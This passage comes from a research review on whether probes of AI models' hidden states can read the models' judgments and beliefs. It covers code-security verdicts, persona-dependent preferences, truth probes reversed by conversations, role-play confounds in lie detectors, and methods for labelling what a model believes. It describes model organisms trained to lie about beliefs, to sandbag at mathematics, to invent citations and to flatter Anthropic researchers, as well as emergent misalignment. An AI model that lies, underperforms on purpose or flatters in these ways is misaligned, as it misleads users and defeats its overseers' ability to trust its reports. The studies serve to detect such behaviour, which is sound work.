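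Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, tested a much more complex probe, which combined hidden states from four layers and learned which tokens in the function to weight most. The prompts also described the threats facing the project and where the rest of the program called the function. With three newer models, the probe classified 58.9–60.0% of functions correctly, 7 to 9 percentage points better than the models' own yes-or-no answers. It got both versions right in 20–22% of pairs and both wrong in 2–3%.

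These figures are close to those in the invented example, where a single cutoff gave 59%, 20% and 1%. The richer design helped, since replacing the learned weights with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in a validation test. But it didn't produce reliable verdicts on single functions. Lbath and Amini now plan to learn a cutoff that depends on the project and the function, which the invented example would also need.

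Removing the extra context and giving the model only the function lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, which was within the margin of error. This doesn't fit well with the idea that missing context is the main obstacle, though Lbath and Amini expect context to matter more for flaws that involve several functions. Detectors that reason over several steps before answering did no better with the same three models, scoring between 52.2% and 59.2%. The benchmark may therefore be hard for any method that doesn't run the code.

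The evidence on model size is mixed. Among Yu and colleagues' three models, probes for single flaw types were more accurate in the larger ones. In the study by Melo and colleagues, models with 13 to 15 billion parameters ranked pairs no better than those with 7 billion. Size doesn't seem to be what limits verdicts, because GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 also gave the same answer for both pieces of code in most pairs. Whether size limits what probes can find in hidden states is an open question, because outside researchers can't read the hidden states of the leading commercial models. Newer models than those discussed here are also already in use.

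Stronger models have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, as Melo and colleagues note. A model working as an agent can run the program and try to attack it. A successful attack shows that the code has a flaw, with no need for a cutoff or a comparison. But if no attack succeeds, the agent still has to decide when it has searched enough, as a human reviewer does.

Another objection is that the labels record which functions had real flaws, not the model's assessment of them. A probe could score 0.648 because the model has no firm assessment or because it has a firm one that is often wrong, and the results don't show which. Cichoń and Dmitruk found nearly the same probe accuracy in models whose verdicts differed widely, which is some evidence that the probes and the verdicts depend on different things.

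### Code the model has not written yet

The code a model writes can also show what it has learned about security. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made tiny random changes to programming tasks and tested whether the resulting code worked and whether it was secure. They tested three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters in five programming languages, always selecting the most probable token to remove almost all randomness from the models' output.

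One task asked for a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. DeepSeek-Coder wrote a version that guarded against a well-known attack by checking whether any file in the archive would end up outside that folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the instructions, the model left the check out. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed to write the check, but whether it used that knowledge depended on a typo unrelated to security. A dispositionalist could treat this as an in-between case.

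Sternfeld and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and type of flaw, so the probes couldn't succeed by learning that some types are harder to avoid. The average AUROC was 0.753 for flaws that arise when code fails to check or clean its input, and 0.674 for flaws that come from one unsafe setting, such as a weak encryption method.

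Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model settles the overall shape of a function early, including whether it will have a checking step, but chooses individual settings only when it reaches them. This is plausible, but the probes predicted whether the code would both work and be secure. Probes that predicted only whether it would work showed a similar pattern (0.731 and 0.675), so the difference may have little to do with security. The researchers propose reading the hidden states while the model writes. If their explanation is right, predictions about settings should improve as the model approaches the relevant line.

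Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, reported a higher figure for correctness. On 444 programming tasks, a probe of Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881, or 0.842 after removing the effect of prompt length. Because the tasks differed, the probe could have done well by detecting which ones were hard. Sternfeld and colleagues compared slightly altered versions of the same task, which vary much less in difficulty.

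Both probes predict what code the model is likely to write. They don't read a judgment about that code, because it doesn't exist yet. Once the function is written, the model can assess it and may find a flaw in what it just wrote.

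## What personas and conversations do to the readings

A model's assessment of a function can also depend on its persona, which is a helpful assistant by default but can be changed by the user. A model that calls a filter inadequate when it writes as a safety engineer might call the same filter excellent when it writes as a salesperson. If a probe's reading changes too, there are three possible explanations. The model may have changed its assessment of the filter. It may have kept its assessment and represented what a salesperson would think. Or the new prompt may have changed what the probe measures, so that the reading no longer has much to do with the filter.

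### A stable scale and a stable judgment

If you carry a Celsius thermometer from a warm kitchen into the garden, the reading might fall from 20 to 5 because the garden is colder. If you stay in the kitchen and switch the thermometer to Fahrenheit, the reading rises from 20 to 68, but the temperature hasn't changed.

Suppose a probe measures how much a model favours a task. Under the default persona, writing a birthday poem scores 2, writing a threatening letter scores −3, and the model chooses the poem. Under a cruel persona, the poem scores −1, the letter scores 1, and the model chooses the letter. The judgment has changed, but the scale is stable, because the model still chooses the task with the higher score. If the scores had changed this way but the model had still chosen the poem, the scale would have changed. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher also needs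 the model's choices or some items whose ratings should stay the same.

### Preferences fitted from choices

Gilg and colleagues looked for a scale of this kind in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They set three tests for an evaluative representation. It should predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, its rating of a task should change when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it should change the model's choices.

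To measure preferences, they collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. They used these choices to fit a utility for each task, a number that measures how strongly the model favours it. Suppose a model chooses task A over B 84% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. If the noise in each comparison follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, A's utility is 1 above B's and B's is 0.5 above C's. A's utility is then 1.5 above C's, so the model should choose A over C about 93% of the time.

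Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that contained only that task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When they tested the probe on a whole topic left out of its training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers, predicted the same utilities less accurately, so the topic and wording of a task don't fully explain the result.

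Readings of single tasks therefore predicted choices between two tasks, as we would expect if the inner-state view were right. This contrasts sharply with the code security results, but a reading of a preference needs no threshold or independent answer key because it only has to match what the model chooses.

Like the axis that Lu and colleagues found, the probe responds to truth, so a high score doesn't always indicate a preferred task. The average scores of true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, which would give AUROCs of roughly 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores were normally distributed.

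### The same tasks under an evil persona

For their second test, Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. They supplied an answer that fulfilled each request, as if the model had written it, and read the probe at the end of the answer. Under Gemma's default persona, the harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones on average. When the prompt described Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, the harmful exchanges scored 1.15 higher.

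Given the same conversations, the text encoder went from −3.23 to −1.01, so it still scored the harmless exchanges higher. But it moved in the same direction as Gemma, which suggests that the wording of the persona prompt accounts for part of the change in Gemma too. Another persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, narrowed the gap in Gemma without reversing it.

The reversal in the headline figures occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. The gap narrowed at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both points in Qwen, but the harmless tasks still scored higher.

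The probe's scores also shifted with smaller changes in preference. When the prompt said "You adore cheese" or its opposite, the change in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example to make the character fascinated or bored by a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma and 26 of 28 with Qwen, the task that matched the new sentence had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks. The tasks themselves hadn't changed, so the probe can't have been reading only their content.

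### How much of the scale do personas share?

A probe trained on the default persona might have learned only what that persona likes. To check, Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six other personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil persona and Aura. They measured each persona's preferences separately and tested the default probe on all of them.

The probe's readings of the model under the evil persona correlated at +0.243 with that persona's preferences. A probe that only reproduced the default persona's preferences should have scored about −0.146, which is the correlation between the two personas' utilities. Probes trained on each of the seven personas also beat this kind of baseline on each of the other six.

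This is good evidence of some shared scale, but the correlation of 0.243 is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. Across the 30 combinations that left out the default persona, the probes' predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona they were trained on (0.67 on average) than with those of the persona being tested (0.43). So a probe trained on the mathematician partly measures how much the current persona likes a task and partly whether it is the sort of task mathematicians like. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

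Gilg and colleagues found that the probes' predictions did not lean especially towards the default assistant's preferences. After they accounted for the preferences of the training persona and the persona under test, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the default assistant's. Some people picture every persona as a mask worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had the default assistant's preferences, the predictions should have leaned towards them whichever persona the model was playing.

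Training a persona into a model's weights can also change which direction predicts the model's preferences. After Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, a new probe predicted its preferences with a correlation of 0.71, while the default probe's correlation was −0.10. Training doesn't always have this effect. In a smaller Llama model, the default probe beat the baseline on all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into it.

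### Steering choices under other personas

Steering tests whether the shared direction influences choices under each persona. Gilg and colleagues added the default probe's direction to the hidden states over one task in a pair and subtracted it over the other. Under Gemma's default persona, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% at one end of the range of steering strengths to 99% at the other. Under the six other personas, it rose from about 5% to 95% on average. Steering along a random direction had no effect.

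The researchers could make the evil persona choose the harmless task in a pair by adding the direction to that task. This suggests that the direction does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If that were its only effect, steering would push the evil persona towards the harmful task, whichever task they added the direction to.

The same steering can still have different effects in different personas. When the model answered open questions about itself under the evil persona, steering raised a judge's rating of its evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default persona, the rating stayed at about 1.02, the bottom of the scale.

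These results support the idea that the direction stays in use while its ratings change, but only for Gemma. In Qwen, where the probe predicted preferences better, steering at the best layer changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Even Gemma doesn't seem to need the direction. When the researchers removed it, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, perhaps because other directions carry the same information.

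Gemma's prompted personas share part of a scale but have different readings on it. The readings and the choices moved together, so the persona's preference had changed. There was no sign that the model itself had a second, unchanged preference, although a probe trained to predict choices would be unlikely to find one.

### Opposite day

A conversation can change a probe's reading even when no one describes a character. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied each answer in turn and recorded Gemma 3 27B's hidden state as it processed "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe on these states to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

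They summarised the results with a margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's, summed over all questions. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, that question contributes 5. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank the wrong answers higher.

Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was opposite day and it should give the opposite of each real answer. After two examples, the margin for new questions was negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The model's own answers to general questions fell from 99% correct to 11.8%.

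One sentence about opposite day is very unlikely to have changed the model's stored information about whether sound travels through a vacuum. As Lampinen and colleagues suggest, the probe had probably learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is the true answer when there are no special instructions. If so, the opposite-day sentence made it clearer what the probe had been detecting all along. Similarly, Jang and colleagues' plain probe turned out to depend partly on the word the model was about to output.

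The remedy was similar too. Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, and labelled the answers by their truth in both cases. Whether an answer suited the situation now predicted its label poorly, so the probe had to rely on something else.

### Conversations that reverse the better probe

Lampinen and colleagues then tested this more robust probe in two long conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma hadn't taken part in either, so the researchers replayed the text as if Gemma had written the model's side.

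The probe still ranked correct answers to general questions above incorrect ones, but it ranked incorrect answers higher on questions about the subject of each conversation. Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern. After the conversation about consciousness, 95% of its answers to general questions were correct, but its score on questions about consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. After the conversation about chakras, its score on the related questions fell from 77.8% to zero. When the researchers held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the readings reversed in much the same way.

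Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions in these same conversations, which makes their finding that general facts held steady slightly less convincing. However, the contrast between general and related questions appeared in all the later layers where they could read truth reliably.

The choice of questions may matter more. One question was "Do you experience qualia?", meaning conscious experiences, and the answer labelled correct was "No". But if the model is playing a conscious character, "you" refers to that character and "Yes" is true. The probe might therefore have still measured truth accurately. A reversal on "Is this function secure?" would be more worrying, because the correct answer doesn't depend on which character the model is playing.

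Other results fit role-play better than a lasting change of mind. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. After the conversation about chakras, Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and the readings moved much of the way back. They conclude that the model was playing a role rather than fundamentally changing its knowledge or beliefs.

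Text framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. The readings hardly moved after the model appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name became conscious. This may be because a model can write a story while remaining the assistant, whereas in the conversations it seemed to have made the claims itself. But there were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in other ways besides framing.

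The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed similar reversals, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. This could be because small models follow long conversations less well, but these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

A steering experiment suggests that a conversation can change the effect of a direction in the model, as well as the readings along it. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, just before the model's reply, that normally pushed the model towards "Yes". After the conversation about chakras, adding the same direction pushed it towards "No" on the related questions. After the conversation about consciousness, the effect stayed roughly the same. These directions came from a different point in the text than the ones that reversed, so the experiment doesn't explain the reversals. But it does show that a successful steering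 test in a short prompt may not carry over to a long one.

### Lie detectors and the default belief

Role-play is a particular problem for lie detectors, because a lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes to be false. When a model plays a flat-earther, it isn't obvious whether the assistant's belief or the character's should count. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use the default assistant's belief, which they define as a stance that the assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They checked for such beliefs by asking the assistant each question five times. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat, because the answer can mislead a user whatever the reason for it.

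The study used Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The 15 personas included a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each prompt described a character without saying how to answer, as in "You are a staunch flat-earther." Each model answered 1,486 questions, once as the assistant and once as a persona that contradicted the facts, which produced 8,916 responses in total.

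Most of the eight earlier probes did reasonably well when each answer appeared with the prompt that had produced it. But every false answer then followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting that prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the persona prompt, so that a probe had to identify the assistant's answer in a context that called for the persona's.

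They also built three tests to find out what else the probes were detecting. In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a game rewarded wrong answers, which made the wrong answer more probable than the right one. In the persona-belief test, the model played Nora, who privately thought that 7 × 6 was 13, but the prompt left the model free to disagree with her. In the compliance test, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets, and an incorrect one came in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

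| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
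| Simple facts plus questions with forced wrong answers (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 once the persona prompt was the same for both answers. Its initial score was high partly because the probe had learned something that usually accompanies honesty. In the compliance test on Llama, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.4, and the exception had ranked the original answers the wrong way round.

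Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe in the table themselves. They started with simple facts in chat format and added questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, for example by telling the model to always answer "No" when the right answer was "Yes". They labelled both possible answers by their truth, so the answer that obeyed the prompt was labelled false. The probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The score of 0.976 under the persona prompts is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

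The new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4 in the same setting. It did worst on fictional personas, scoring only 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a detailed fictional world may be hard to separate from the real one inside the model. The meaning of the question may also change, as with "you". "Does British law permit only one political party?" has a different answer if it refers to the Britain of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

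Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The same training method can produce probes that measure different things in different models. For example, the probe based on information in the prompt scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama and 0.989 on Gemma 3.

### Does a persona change what the model treats as true?

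The strong result for the new probe suggests that information about the truth remains readable while a model plays a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how far role-play shifts that information. They used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin in 1882, and compared false statements each persona would have accepted with false statements it would have rejected. Darwin would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the model adopted Darwin's worldview, the reading for the first statement should rise and the reading for the second should not.

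Von Klinski and colleagues tested answers that the models had generated in character. Sturgeon and colleagues instead put the statements in the user's message, so the model was reading claims it might never have generated. They report that placing the statements in the model's own turn didn't significantly change the results.

Their probe was built from plain factual sentences, following Marks and Tegmark. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe of this kind at layer 18 of Llama 3.3 70B, and it did little better than guessing. Sturgeon and colleagues found the same weakness in chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30, but at layer 56 their probe separated true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.92. Readings from layer 56 are therefore more reliable here.

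The scores are on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training Llama on 300 answers in a persona's voice made it claim the persona's identity almost every time. Yet the score for statements the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements from the same era scored 0.86.

The model's behaviour likewise showed only weak commitment to the persona's false beliefs. When Sturgeon and colleagues had it assert one of these beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements. The model could withdraw a claim without dropping the character. In an exchange from their summary of the work, it withdraws the claim about the aether while still speaking as Darwin, because he is no physicist.

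Training Llama more thoroughly, on a written description of a character's outlook and on reflections in that character's voice, had a larger effect. The model then stood by the persona's false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. Truth readings for those beliefs rose by 0.20 more than readings for false statements the persona would have rejected. With the lighter training, this difference was close to zero (−0.03).

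Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, leads to bad behaviour on many subjects. In Llama, the readings of statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model stood by 56% of all the false statements tested and reasoned consistently from 82% of them.

Heavier training also changed the scale. The truth directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each altered model and set its 0 and 1 using statements with known answers. The reported rise for the misaligned models was at least as large with the original probe, so recalibration alone doesn't explain it.

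### Whose judgment changed?

Representationalists would expect the model to keep its own assessment and represent the persona's opinion separately. The results on well-known facts under short persona prompts fit this expectation best. Sturgeon and colleagues also found a separate direction for what a persona would endorse. This direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, and it distinguished with 95% accuracy between false statements the persona would have believed and false statements it would have rejected. However, the believed statements were mostly outdated theories and the rejected ones included invented events, so the direction may partly measure what kind of falsehood a statement is.

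The two conversations that reversed the better probe are harder for representationalists to explain. They can say that the probe was again tracking the model's role, and the readings that switched with the speaker support this. But they then need a probe that tracks the model's own view throughout such a conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues didn't find one. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues is an obvious candidate, but they tested it only on single questions after a short prompt.

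Dispositionalists would ask how far each change spreads. A request to play Darwin excuses a model's false statement about the aether, just as Joe's stinginess excused his denial that he had beer. The excuse is stronger if the model withdraws the statement when pressed. A model that defends a false claim and reasons from it without a persona prompt is much closer to believing* it. The misaligned models do this for some claims. The thoroughly trained Darwin is less clear, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested it with the persona prompt in place.

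*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model that falls in between. Researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood. The model then acted as if it believed the falsehood only when the prompt called it Qwen3. The question of what this model believes seems to have no good answer unless we specify which persona is active.

If a model forms a judgment only when the question comes up, the persona is one of the inputs. A salesperson and a safety engineer give different weight to the same weakness in a filter, so a model playing each in turn may assess it twice and reach two conclusions without changing an existing judgment. This view fits the preference results well, because each persona's ratings changed along with its choices and showed no sign of the default assistant's ratings underneath. It is less convincing for simple facts,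 which the model can recall whichever persona it is playing.

All three answers depend on how the default assistant relates to the model. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reports an argument about this between the philosopher David Chalmers and the researcher Jack Lindsey. Chalmers holds that Claude "realizes the assistant" rather than merely playing it, which would make the assistant's judgments the closest thing to the model's own. Lindsey asks about the case where the same model writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. If the model only plays Kennedy, it is unclear why it would do more than play the assistant.

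The choice of default persona matters little for facts, because a good default belief also has to be true. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the facts, so their probe could be tracking truth, common knowledge or the assistant's view. For a judgment such as "this safeguard is adequate", there may be nothing to check the assistant's view against, in which case the default judgment would just be the verdict the assistant usually gives.

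Which reading is more useful depends on the purpose. A customer who gets a glowing review of the filter from a model playing a salesperson would want to know what the assistant would have said about it. But if that salesperson is in charge of the launch, whoever put it there needs to know how the current persona rates the filter, because that rating is likely to affect what the model does.

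## How anyone can know what the model judged

To train a probe for either rating, the default assistant's or the current persona's, researchers need examples whose ratings they already know. For "Paris is in France", they can look up the answer and assume that a capable model's answer matches. There is nowhere to look up whether a model rates a filter as adequate, so they have to find that out some other way before training the probe.

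### Three sources of labels

Researchers take their labels from the true answer, from the model's own verdict, or from the model's answer to a neutral prompt. These sources can give different labels. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a user asks it to lose a quiz on purpose. It then denies that Sydney is the capital. The denial is true, so the true answer and the model's verdict both label the claim "false". Only the model's answer to a neutral prompt, that Sydney is the capital, reveals its belief.

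A probe trained on labels taken from true answers learns to detect correctness. For capital cities, that usually amounts to detecting what the model believes, because capable models know nearly all of them. A judgment about safeguards may have no correct label. A panel of experts could supply one, but it would reflect the panel's opinion, as the physicians' labels did in the medical study, and the model's judgment might differ.

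Researchers can use the model's verdicts as labels for any judgment, because they need no answer key. But a probe trained on these labels can learn whatever produces the verdict, such as a tendency to approve or the word "Yes", as Jang and colleagues' plain probe partly did. This problem is easy to notice with capital cities, because a capable model that denies that Paris is in France is probably not reporting its belief. An odd verdict on a safeguard doesn't reveal the problem, because it could be the model's honest opinion.

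### Asking without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used method for getting labels from neutral questions in *The MASK Benchmark*. They wanted to measure how often models lie, so they needed to know what the models believe. Each of their 1,528 examples has a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. They also ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral replies agree, they count the shared answer as the model's belief, and a different answer under pressure as a lie. If the replies conflict, or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief".

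As a check, the researchers took GPT-4o out of the role it had been playing and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had given a definite answer under pressure. So for factual claims, the method identifies something a model can often recognise in its own behaviour.

Asking neutrally about a safeguard is harder, because the prompt has to state what the safeguard is for and usually suggests who is asking. The model may be encouraged to raise doubts if the question comes from a safety engineer, or to approve if it comes from a manager about to launch a product, and it is hard to think of a neutral asker. Ren and colleagues left out examples that depended on subjective opinion, so their results don't show how well the method works for such judgments. They also tried to avoid prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these might change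 the belief they wanted to measure. This is difficult to do when a model reviews a safeguard, since nearly everything useful in the prompt is new evidence.

Consistent replies don't guarantee a settled view either. Suppose a model has no firm opinion of a filter and calls it adequate in a random 60% of its replies. The probability that it gives the same answer to three neutral questions is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. If it answered two indirect questions the same way, the probability that all five replies agree would be about 0.09.

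Suppose a model approves a filter in 19 of 20 reviews but relies on it alone in only 2 of 20 plans. If a researcher asked it three times, in neutral terms, whether the filter is adequate, it would say yes all three times about 86% of the time, and the researcher would record that the model firmly believes the filter is adequate. But asking whether the filter is adequate is asking for a review, so the answers don't show how the model plans.

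### How often such labels change on inspection

These labels can be unreliable. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from open-weight models in 12 settings designed to produce lies. They looked for cases where a model's answer under pressure contradicted its neutral answer, then had GPT-5 review those cases with full information about how each had arisen. The review changed about 25% of the labels.

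The labels were least stable in a setting that resembles evaluative judgment, which tested whether models judged a message differently when it was presented as their own. After GPT-5's review, 46% of the labels in that setting were unstable. This was partly because a hint can change a model's answer at random, in either direction, and the original labels counted every change towards the hint as flattery. If the model that approves 60% of the time answers once neutrally and once under pressure that has no effect on it, the two answers will differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, and a researcher might label all of those as lies.

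The revised labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on only 8 of 10 factual examples, and Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

Wrong labels can mislead any detector trained on them. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but the AUROC on other kinds stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. These detectors were whole models rather than probes, but a probe would learn from the same labels. One possible explanation for the weaker results on other kinds of lie is that some statements labelled as lies were sincere, because the prompt had changed what the model believed. If so, the detectors may have learned to recognise a change of context instead of a lie.

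### When the prompt changes the belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had already warned, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that researchers often establish a model's belief in one context and assume that the model still holds it in another. To show how this assumption can fail, they gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (the instructions a developer puts before a conversation) that said it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini says that it is Gemini in other conversations, so a researcher who relied on its answers in neutral conversations would label its claim to be Qwen as a lie.

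But Gemini stopped claiming to be Qwen only when Smith and colleagues presented convincing evidence that it couldn't be, or used prompts similar to those used to break a model's safety training. When they gave Gemini roles from the MASK benchmark, it almost always dropped the role when simply asked to stop role-playing and describe itself. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was.

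Obedience to instructions alone doesn't seem to explain Gemini's behaviour. If it did, telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen or assigning it a far-fetched character should have worked just as well, but neither had the same effect. Models also rated the Qwen prompts as much more plausible than those from MASK. This fits the idea that a model adopts a claim when the claim is believable and plays along when it isn't. But the evidence is all behavioural, so it can't rule out a separate internal record that still identified the model as Gemini.

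A model's identity is an unusual kind of fact because a developer's instructions are fairly good evidence about it, whereas they are much weaker evidence about the capital of France. Judgments about safeguards are more like identity, since the model's only information about a particular filter comes from the prompt. Its verdict in another conversation is therefore a poor guide to its current judgment.

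A researcher might ask the model again in the same context. Smith and colleagues agree that this often works, as long as the answers stay consistent when the question is reworded. But if the model is keeping up a lie in that context, its answers are unreliable, and the researcher has to rely on other contexts.

### What a label for belief would have to capture

Smith and colleagues attribute beliefs by taking Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for a belief but isn't necessary. A representationalist would say it is both. If Smith and colleagues are right, a probe's failure to find such a representation can't justify concluding that the model has no belief.

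Whether a representation is sufficient is also disputed. Smith and colleagues say only that it "perhaps" is, and Schwitzgebel denied that it was in the case of Andi, whose stored sentence about giraffes had no effect on her. A researcher would therefore need supporting evidence from the model's behaviour before using a probe's reading as a label.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret because, as Moore and Botterill pointed out, what people do with a belief depends partly on what they want. If a dog waits until its owner leaves the room before taking food from the table, we can infer something about what it expects the owner to do, because we know it wants the food. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In an ordinary chat, the model's only actions are further statements. Smith and colleagues suggest that models working as agents would give better evidence,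 because they can act against what they have said.

The content of a belief may also be less definite than a label requires. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the flat. Similarly, a model that calls a filter "adequate" may not definitely mean either "good enough to launch" or "as good as most filters".

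### Training a known belief into a model

Researchers can also try to create the belief themselves by writing many documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat an invented fact as true, and then training a model on them. If this works, they know what the model believes and can label its statements accordingly.

But someone still has to check that the training worked. Smith and colleagues cite tests by Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, in which the training sometimes failed to produce the intended belief, more often when the fact was implausible. In experiments with different kinds of document, stating the fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with the invented world helped most. Making the documents look realistic or credible mattered much less.

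A belief can also pass simple tests and fail harder ones, so one question is not enough to show that a model holds it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to believe whatever facts appeared in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than stating a fact to an ordinary model, but the resulting beliefs were weaker than when a model was trained on a single fact, and the models gave them up when someone argued against them over several turns.

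### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) applied stricter checks to models trained to lie. These are examples of model organisms, which are models that researchers give a known trait so they can test methods on them. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

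They then built 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly at mathematics when asked in English, invented academic citations, or praised the work of anyone who seemed to be an Anthropic researcher. To make each one, they wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. A second model lightly edited the responses, and they then trained the original model on them without the prompt.

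Cooney and colleagues checked the beliefs in two ways. They discarded any response where the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave some of the models new tasks where the belief was relevant but not asked about. For example, a model might have to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. When trained to believe something about the user's gender, the older Qwen version acted on it in 60% of these tasks and the newer one in 78%. The models that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94% of new problems. The researchers didn't expect 100%, because a model can answer many of these questions acceptably without using the belief.

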